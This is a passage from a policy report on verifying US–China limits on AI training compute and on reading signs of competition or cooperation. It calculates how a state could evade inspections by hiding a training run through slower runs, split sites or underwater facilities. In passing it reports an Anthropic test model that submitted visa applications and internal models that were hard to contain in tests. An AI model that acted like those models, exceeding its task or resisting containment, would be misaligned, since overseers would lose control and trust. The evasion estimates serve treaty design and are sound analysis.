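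Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. This was one small test, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

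Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night while most businesses don't. But cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also have steady demand, and a government could falsify the records. There are also many small sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW worldwide. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 innocent sites, inspectors would have to investigate 200 false alarms.

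Satellite pictures also can't show who is using a data centre. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal the user, because AI companies sometimes rent computing power in secret.

### What the chips are running

Inspectors inside a data centre can learn much more. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft described earlier, they would monitor declared sites continuously, with cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The draft compares this to American slaughterhouses, which can't operate unless a government inspector is present.

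Switching chips off is reliable, but it also stops AI services that the agreement allows. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to check compliance while the chips stay on. Devices attached to the cables between chips could record the data passing through and compare it with what the owner says the chips are doing. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work on a small set of computers that both sides trust. If the results matched, and the declared work accounted for all the computing power in the building, the owner would have little capacity left for a secret training run.

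The secure processors that Aarne and Petrie discuss could replace many inspectors by checking each chip's work automatically, but both governments would have to trust the processors. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening an encryption standard, so Beijing would not simply accept an American design. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing one jointly, or putting two processors in every device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their results differ.

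The factories would need watching too. If inspectors take apart a random fraction *p* of finished devices, and a cheat has tampered with *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If inspectors checked one device in 1,000, a cheat who tampered with 1,000 devices would have a 63% chance of getting caught. With 5,000 devices, the chance would be more than 99%. Sampling therefore works well against a large secret training run but badly against theft, because a single tampered device might be enough to copy a powerful model, and inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of catching it.

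None of this hardware is ready to support a treaty. Scher and Thiergart estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) that secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but said that many of the technologies had not yet been built or tested. They expect that, until this work is done, a determined state could get around both the built-in and the attached devices.

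### What the laboratories have learned

Research leaves fewer physical traces than computing. Inspectors could regularly interview AI researchers about their work, and a whistleblower programme could protect researchers and give them a confidential way to report violations. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that few people can advance the most capable AI, so others might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme.

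A banned project is much harder to keep secret when more people know about it. If each of them has an independent 1% chance of reporting it each year, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 87% with 200 people, but only 18% with 20. Real employees aren't independent, since a government can choose loyal ones and threaten them all, and a Chinese researcher who spoke to foreign inspectors would be taking a serious risk. If AI systems can do most of the research, fewer people need to know about the project, which makes it less likely that someone will report it.

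Checking that a country has given up a model it already trained may be impossible. Barnett calls verifying a model's deletion an unsolved problem. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and training creates many copies. A government that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it. An agreement is therefore much more likely to work if it begins before anyone has trained the model it is meant to prevent.

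### Openness and security

Inspections that prove compliance can also reveal secrets. Someone who can examine an American training run closely enough to tell what kind of run it is may be able to steal the model or copy the methods behind it. The leading country has more to lose from this, and it is also the one whose restraint rivals most want to check.

Inspections can also make a data centre easier to attack, because an inspector who learns where it gets its power and cooling also learns how to disable it. Its location is less sensitive, since anyone can already find the biggest sites on satellite images. More fundamentally, chips are easiest to monitor in a few large facilities, whereas Mazarr and others who want AI infrastructure to survive an attack would disperse and hide it. A country that accepted inspections would give up some of that protection in exchange for knowing what its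 rival was doing.

Good design can reduce the loss of secrets. In the 1980s, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell which missile they were looking at without learning how to build its warhead. A monitoring device could analyse a training run inside a sealed room and report only whether it had exceeded the agreed limit. A government would then learn whether its rival was keeping the agreement, but not how far ahead the rival was. This would be another advantage, because teams in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman took more risks when they knew how capable their rivals were.

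Military sites are the hardest to check, because a government may refuse to let inspectors in whether or not it has AI chips there. Barnett suggests using satellite images, nearby power infrastructure and supply-chain records to show that large numbers of chips haven't gone to these sites. He also cites the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026, so governments would be negotiating AI inspections after letting the nuclear ones lapse.

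### Could a country hide a training run?

Suppose a government secretly wants to do a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs had probably passed that size by early 2026. The number of chips it needs is

*N* = *C* / (*f* × *u* × *T*),

where *C* is the number of operations, *f* is how many operations a chip can do each second, *u* is the share of that speed it achieves in practice and *T* is the length of the run in seconds. As before, assume H100 chips that can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and achieve 40% of that. Assume also that the run lasts 120 days, and that each chip and its supporting equipment use 1 kilowatt, in line with Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 MW for 10,000 chips.

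| Size of run | Chips | Power | Would satellites reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 240 | 0.24 MW | No |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 2,400 | 2.4 MW | Probably not |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 24,000 | 24 MW | Yes, unless someone concealed it |
| 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 240,000 | 240 MW | Almost certainly |

The run would use as much electricity as about 24,000 American homes. The government could probably get the 24,000 chips it would need, since that is about 2% of the roughly one million that nobody has accounted for. If the chips that went through Malaysia cost $30,000 each, there were about 100,000 of them, enough for four such projects.

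A slower training run would be easier to hide. Spread over a full year, the same run would need about 7,900 chips and 8 MW, too little for satellites to detect reliably. The government could also split the work between several sites, though this would make training less efficient, or build somewhere unusual. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a country could in principle put 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but that this would be much harder than other ways of cheating. Such a project would be easiest to detect during construction, when the builders would need specialised manufacturers and ships.

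Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. But its builders would have to evade every method of detection at once. If satellites, chip records and informants each had an independent 50% chance of exposing the project, the chance that at least one would expose it is 87.5%. That chance would be lower if the same precautions defeated several methods.

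These numbers matter for choosing a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a certain size. Two set the limit at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, one at 10<sup>25</sup>, and MIRI's at 10<sup>24</sup>. Satellites could do much to enforce a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> but would be nearly useless for enforcing MIRI's, which would depend on tracking almost every chip.

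### Falling costs

The hardest objection to answer is that any limit on computing power goes out of date as AI gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026), Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

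If the computing power needed for training fell that fast, a limit would be 169 times too high after two years. But Roodman and Bye measured the cost of using a model, which can fall much faster than the cost of training one. Part of the fall comes from better chips and competition. They found that costs drop at a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge extra for something nobody else sells.

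Developers can also make a model cheaper to use by spending more on its training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training can cut the computing power needed to run a model about tenfold. Part of the fall in prices therefore came from larger training runs, which a limit would prevent. The same paper estimates that better algorithms cut the price of using open models by a factor of only about 3.2 a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8.

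The compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability is falling, but estimates of how fast vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about tenfold, but its individual estimates range from twofold to 400-fold, and it calls its own method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds a fast decline but advises against trusting the exact numbers.

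The table shows what these rates would mean for the 24,000-chip project. The second column gives the time until the project needs only 10,000 chips, roughly the fewest that satellites can reliably detect. The third gives the time until 16 chips could do the work in a year, a cluster size that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

| Yearly fall in training cost | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 16 chips are enough |
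|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10 months | 5.6 years |
| 10-fold | 5 months | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 1.5 years |

So satellites would lose track of such a project within a year even on the slowest assumption, while a regime that tracked nearly every chip might work for one and a half to nearly six years. Better chips would shorten all these times. The objection therefore holds for any fixed limit, but it doesn't settle how much time the limit would provide.

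The falling cost of using AI causes a different problem. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, an agreement would have to control even small clusters, and this gets harder as running the model gets cheaper. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, entirely because less hardware was needed, a group that needs 10,000 chips to run a large team of AI agents today would need about 60 in two years. Roodman and Bye's finding is therefore a stronger argument against trying to contain a dangerous model than against trying to prevent its training.

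Governments could respond by lowering the limit, as MIRI's draft allows. To keep up with a threefold yearly fall, they would have to cut it by two-thirds every year. Each cut would bring more companies and universities under the rules and force inspectors to look for smaller clusters. Eventually the limit would cover computers that millions of people own.

They could also restrict research that makes training cheaper, as the same draft proposes. A limit on computing power would probably slow this research anyway, since researchers need computers to test their ideas. Barnett thinks governments would need some direct restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. But the restrictions would be hard to define, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. They would also be hard to enforce once AI systems could do the research themselves,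 so they would work best if they began before then.

An agreement doesn't have to last forever. Two years might be enough to finish the monitoring hardware and make progress on controlling AI, after which governments could negotiate new limits with better tools. But if both countries know when the agreement expires, each has reason to prepare to speed up AI development at that point, and perhaps to start early, just as cooperation breaks down in a repeated game when the players know which round is the last. Governments could reduce this temptation by making the agreement renew automatically unless one of them gave several months' notice, with inspections continuing until the notice period ended.

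## Which indicators would show which scenario is unfolding

No inspectors check American or Chinese AI projects today, so outsiders have to judge where the two countries are heading from public signs such as summits, chip sales and company announcements. Most of these signs fit more than one scenario, since governments hold summits even during an all-out race.

### What makes an indicator useful

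A sign is good evidence for a scenario only if it is much likelier under that scenario than under the others. Suppose an analyst puts the odds that the United States and China are heading for a cooperative framework at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The two governments then hold talks about AI. The analyst thinks the chance of talks was 0.9 if cooperation was coming and 0.6 if it wasn't, since rivals often talk. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

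new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign with cooperation / chance of the sign without it).

The talks raise the odds of cooperation to 1/4 × 0.9/0.6, or 0.375 to 1, a probability of 27%. If the governments instead let each other's inspectors into their data centres, and the analyst had put the chance of that at 0.5 with cooperation and 0.02 without it, the odds would rise to 6.25 to 1, a probability of 86%.

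| Sign | Chance with cooperation | Chance without it | Probability of cooperation if the sign appears | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Inspectors | 0.5 | 0.02 | 86% | 11% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a sign's absence can be fairly strong evidence even when its presence would be weak evidence. Two governments about to cooperate would almost certainly be talking, so a refusal to talk would be fairly strong evidence that they aren't about to cooperate. The absence of inspectors is weaker evidence, because inspections might come late even if cooperation was coming.

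Inspections are a better indicator to watch than talks, even though the analyst expects to see inspectors only about 12% of the time and talks 66% of the time. Averaged over seeing and not seeing the indicator, checking for inspections would move the analyst's estimate by about 15 percentage points, compared with 10 for talks.

Analysts can easily count the same evidence twice. If one summit produced five friendly announcements and an analyst treated each as a separate sign as strong as the talks, the estimated probability of cooperation would rise to 65%. It should stay near 27% if all five came from one decision to have a pleasant summit.

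Secrecy causes a different problem, because a lack of public reports is weak evidence about anything governments are good at hiding. Suppose the chance that the two countries sabotage each other's AI projects in a given year is 60% under unchecked competition and 20% under a working balance of power, but only one such campaign in ten becomes public. A year without reports of sabotage would then lower the probability of competition, relative to balance, only from 50% to 49%.

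### Twelve indicators

The table gives the expected reading for each indicator under each scenario. An early sign is one that could appear while governments still have time to change course.

| Indicator | Unchecked competition | Balance of power | Cooperation | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | The leader tries to widen it | It stays narrow, or deterrents make it matter less | Agreed limits keep it stable | Early, but public tests can mislead |
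| Secrecy about internal models | Rivals can only guess what exists | Rivals know roughly what exists, but not how it works | Developers declare their largest projects | Early, but can mislead |
| State control of laboratories | Governments push them to go faster | Governments protect them and limit what they may threaten | Governments hold them to agreed limits | Early, but can mislead |
| Protection of data centres | Each side hides its fastest projects | Projects can survive an attack, or both sides leave them exposed | Inspectors can find them | Can mislead |
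| Sabotage or threats of it | Frequent, to gain or erase a lead | Threats are clear and attacks rare | Only against a party that breaks the rules | Often hidden |
| Declared red lines | None, or vague ones that nobody respects | Specific, with a known response | Part of an agreement | Early |
| Costly commitments | None that slow a country down | Each gives up some means of disarming the other | Each gives up or delays valuable AI | Early and hard to fake |
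| Inspection | Refused | Mostly spying and satellites | Regular, including at sensitive sites | Late, but strong |
| Chip trade | Denial and smuggling | Enough trade to keep the two level or dependent on each other | Sales depend on where the chips are and what they run | Can mislead |
| Military use | AI takes over more decisions to save time | AI stays away from nuclear forces | Both accept limits that they can check | Early, if procurement is public |
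| Talks and hotlines | They exist, but no limits follow | Governments use them in a crisis | They lead to limits | Early, but can mislead |
| Leaders' stated fear of losing control | Rare, or a reason to win first | Mostly about the rival's AI | Both state it and then act on it | Early, but can mislead |

Competition and balance are the hardest scenarios to tell apart because rivals build quickly and keep secrets in both. They differ in whether anything holds a government back when it has a chance to pull ahead. Outsiders rarely see such restraint, and a government that held back out of fear might give another reason. Red lines make deterrence easier to identify. If Beijing publicly named a kind of project it wouldn't tolerate and Washington then stopped just short of it, deterrence would be the most likely explanation.

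State control of laboratories can be a misleading indicator because every scenario involves some of it. A government needs companies to comply whether it is running a crash programme or keeping a treaty. What it tells them to do is therefore a better indicator than how much control it has. Chip sales to China are also ambiguous, because the US government might allow them out of trust, under pressure from Nvidia, or because it thinks they help American industry.

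Politicians' expressions of fear are weak indicators because they are easy to make. In October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that advanced AI could pose serious risks and said the challenge needs international cooperation, according to IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026). He was answering a reporter's question about preventing laboratories from building systems that could threaten humanity, so he would probably have said something similar in any scenario. Fear could also lead a leader to conclude that his own country should build such systems first.

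Most of the table concerns relations between states. Predd and colleagues argue that people will benefit from AI only if humans also keep meaningful agency, and that human agency and stability between rivals depend on each other. Two governments could have a calm balance of power, with good readings in most rows, while both slowly lost control of their AI.

### How one sign changes meaning as AGI approaches

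The CNAS report on superpowers and AGI divides the transition into four phases: both superpowers are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, only one has it, and both have it. An indicator that is harmless in one phase can be alarming in the next.

While both countries are still pursuing AGI, a company that stops telling outsiders about its best models is usually trying to keep competitors from copying it. A foreign government would therefore learn little from this secrecy.

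If the company's country seems close to AGI, the rival has to consider whether the company is using the same silence to hide an intelligence explosion, and it may not have long to find out. Secrecy is most likely to provoke theft, sabotage or a preventive attack at this point. But the company might also be quiet because it found the model dangerous and stopped, which is what a worried rival should want, and the rival can't tell the difference from outside.

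Once one country has AGI, secrecy about how to build it helps keep it from terrorists, which even the country's rival could value. Secrecy about what the AGI is for is much worse, because the rival needs to know whether its nuclear deterrent is safe. When both countries have AGI, they might settle into something like the Cold War nuclear arrangement, in which Washington and Moscow kept their warhead designs secret but told each other how many missiles they had. Secrecy about designs would then be compatible with a stable balance, but a sudden refusal to discuss numbers would be a bad sign.

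CNAS warns that the phases might blur together if the arrival of AGI is neither a single event nor something others can observe. A government might then interpret a sign in a way that would be right in a different phase. If Anthropic's research has sped up as much as METR thinks, some people in Beijing may take secrecy as a sign that the second phase has begun, while Americans who expect years of further work treat it as ordinary business.

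CNAS recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance thresholds that frontier systems pass. Inputs such as chips and electricity give earlier warning, while test results better show what the AI can do. CNAS also recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. If Beijing learned of such an exercise, it would probably treat it as an indicator too.

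### The White House Accord

State control of American laboratories has increased since September, although on paper it is still mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the terms as voluntary commitments to safety practices.

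*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page accord that sets out four layers of protection. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The signatories accepted that turning these measures into law might eventually make sense, but the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

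*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

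The accord is weak evidence for any scenario. A government trying to win a race and a government preparing for a treaty would both prefer that their companies' models didn't break into other people's computers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which sounds like competition. The accord could become more informative if an auditor's finding delayed a model worth billions of dollars. The company would then have made a costly commitment, and foreign governments could ask to see the same auditor's reports.

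The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification of such incidents, and one of the leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system.

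This reporting system also matters for relations with China. The usefulness of a hotline between the two governments depends on it, because Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident that an American company has kept to itself.

The government may still leave much of this to the industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let companies create their own body to write safety and security standards. The Justice Department has taken a firmer line. *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 3 December the department issued guidance for prosecutors judging compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI, and that officials highlighted independent testing and controls on AI agents.

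### Government access and unreleased models

The government has more say over new models than the accord suggests. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argues that the result works like a licensing system. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

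The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, also examines AI models before their release. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that these examinations are more thorough than the public knew and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and VandeHei could not fully explain why it keeps this quiet.

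A government that stops some releases can restrain its companies, which any agreement would require. But the choice of the NSA makes this sign hard to interpret from abroad. An agency that sees a new model a month before everyone else can look for dangers in it, and also for ways to use it against foreign computers. Chinese officials cannot tell which the NSA is doing, and would be imprudent to assume it is only looking for dangers.

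Companies also have models that the public hasn't seen. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their company could safely release its strongest models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

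If these reports are right, measurements of the gap between the two countries are less reliable than they look, because they compare public models. Suppose the best public Chinese model is six months behind the best public American one. If the strongest internal American model is four months ahead of its public counterpart and the Chinese one is only a month ahead, the real gap is nine months. If Chinese companies were instead holding back four months of progress and American companies one, the real gap would be three months.

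A company that withholds a model may be acting cautiously, or it may be using the model to design its successor. In the second case, withholding the model keeps competitors and foreign governments from learning anything while the company moves ahead as fast as before. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know whether, and how much, the company's own researchers use the model. An auditor under the accord could find this out and publish it without revealing how the model works.

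### The December cryptography findings

In December 2026, governments and the public learned that AI had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that keeps internet traffic private. A state that could exploit such weaknesses might read a rival's messages or impersonate the rival's officials. The companies and the US government therefore had to decide whom to tell about the discovery. Their decisions can be compared with those expected under each scenario.

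The companies had been quite open about earlier findings. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. In late November, Anthropic published work on lattice cryptography, the basis of several newer standards, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the government.

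The companies began talking privately with the administration about their more serious findings in the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

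The public heard about it on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice that day. The two descriptions may be about different people, since a weakness that only a large state could exploit would hardly matter to someone shopping online but could matter a great deal to an army.

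The NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand both quantum computers and the weaknesses that the companies found. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. An upgrade can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The same day, eight technology companies backed the call to upgrade. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

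On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The dates would have helped a foreign government estimate how far ahead the companies' internal models were.

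The United States briefed at least one ally, Britain, whose cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). No public account describes a similar briefing for China.

The content of the NSA's request to the companies is in dispute. The New York Times reported that in recent weeks the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (recounted in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause, and wrote that it was unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

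On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, as DiMolfetta (2026) noted the same day in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*. The NSA could ask for a pause in one small field and still truthfully say that it wasn't slowing AI as a whole. The request therefore probably happened in some form, though the two reports of it may share sources and shouldn't count as fully independent.

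| What happened | Unchecked competition | Balance of power | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companies told their own government first | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Washington publicly urged everyone to upgrade | Somewhat surprising, because it alerts China too | Expected, if resilience is the aim | Expected |
| Nobody published the methods | Expected | Expected | Expected, with more shared in private |
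| The NSA reportedly asked for a pause, partly for fear of Chinese theft | Plausible | Plausible | More likely as part of a pause on both sides |
| No public sign that Washington briefed Beijing | Expected | Fairly likely | Surprising |

Only the second and last rows help much in telling the scenarios apart. Suppose an analyst starts with probabilities of 50% for competition, 30% for balance and 20% for cooperation. Under those scenarios, in that order, the analyst puts the chance of a public warning at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, and the chance of no visible briefing for Beijing at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. If both occur, multiplying the three numbers for each scenario and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives about 41% for competition, 41% for balance and 17% for cooperation.

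On these numbers, the case slightly favours a balance of power based on resilience, but that depends on how unlikely a public warning would be in a race. A government that wanted to read Chinese messages would have a reason not to prompt Chinese engineers to upgrade their encryption. It might still issue the warning, because American banks and armed forces rely on the same mathematics and nobody could replace it across a whole economy in secret. If the warning was equally likely under all three scenarios, the probability of competition rises to 56%, balance is at 32% and cooperation falls to 12%. Reasonable people could disagree about which set of numbers is better.

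The secrecy is weaker evidence against cooperation than it seems. Anthropic published the lattice work within days of the government's warning but withheld the other findings. The simplest explanation is that the companies withhold attacks on systems people still depend on, which they would also do in a cooperative world.

The companies had expected to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in several years' time, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. This haste is more telling, because a company wouldn't rush such an expensive change to support a press release. It is good evidence that they take the threat seriously, though it doesn't help much in predicting how the United States and China will treat each other.

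If the reported pause turned out to be real and effective, it would show that the US government can stop a promising line of AI research within weeks. But Beijing would have no reason to feel reassured by a pause that Washington won't confirm and reportedly sought partly to keep the results from China. The companies didn't announce a pause in their statement. Their reasoning was the same as the case for racing, that someone else will do the work anyway. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and pointed out that American laboratories aren't the only ones.

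If breaking a cipher still takes an enormous number of chips, as VandeHei's account implies, stolen research would be less useful to a country that is short of them. This would give Washington another reason to restrict chip exports and Beijing another reason to want more chips.

### Where the readings conflict

Trump says that AI companies should police themselves, but the US government privately blocks some of their models. A country in a race might let its companies police themselves. The blocking could fit a country that is learning to restrain its companies, or one that wants to use the models before anyone else.

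Relations with China are just as mixed. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and warn each other of accidents, but in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still gave no start date for the alert channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The new American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Taken alone, the summit would suggest cooperation and the Commerce Department's actions would suggest a race.

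The cryptography case exposes a gap in the planned channel, which is meant for serious incidents involving AI models. If a company finds a weakness in a widely used cipher while deliberately testing a model, that isn't an accident, so Washington may feel no obligation to report it. Yet Beijing could find the discovery more threatening than most accidents.

The measured capability gap between the two countries has been fairly steady, but reports of much stronger internal models suggest that it may not reflect the actual gap.

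The strongest indicators mostly agree, and they fit unchecked competition best. Neither country lets the other inspect its AI projects or has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become, and neither appears to have declared which AI projects it would use force to stop. Most signs of cooperation, such as talks, statements of concern and Bessent's description of a pledge about military AI, involve little commitment. The best sign of a balance of power is the push to protect American networks, but a country would also want secure networks in a race.

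### What to watch in 2027

A warning through the US–China channel about an embarrassing accident would be one of the most informative events of the year. Suppose the chance of such a warning in a given year is 40% if cooperation is coming and 5% if it isn't. If the probability of cooperation starts at 20%, one warning would raise it to 67%, while a year without one would lower it only to 14%. Admitting inspectors would be stronger evidence, but a warning could come much sooner because it needs no treaty or new technology. Evidence that one government had hidden a serious accident that affected the other would be nearly as informative, but would make cooperation less likely.

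In the United States, the deadlines at the end of December and January will show whether the companies keep their unenforceable promises. Hiring an auditor is easy, so missing the deadline for it would be more informative than meeting it. The harder test will come when an auditor objects to a model that a company badly wants to release. Two further indicators are what happens if the company releases the model anyway, and whether the task force has proposed any binding rules by the time its 120 days run out in February.

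If companies disclosed when they finished training each model as well as when they released it, outsiders could see how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. If the delay grew from three months to nine while a company's researchers kept using the model, that would be a warning of a hidden lead. The same delay would suggest restraint if the company left the model unused.

Chinese researchers might also announce the same cryptographic weaknesses, or China's government might suddenly order its banks and ministries to replace algorithms that Washington never named. Either would suggest that the American lead was short or that the secret had leaked. If neither happens for a year, the lead may be longer than public tests imply, although China's government would also keep quiet if it had found the weaknesses and wanted to exploit them.

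The most useful evidence of a balance of power rather than a race would be visible restraint after a government sets a specific red line. For example, China might announce that it would treat fully automated AI research as a threat to its security, and an American company might then keep humans in charge of its research and let outsiders confirm it. If an American company crossed the line and China didn't respond, that would suggest the deterrent had failed. Neither outcome can be observed until a government states its red line, and the longer the American and Chinese governments wait, the more likely a company is to cross a line that neither has announced.
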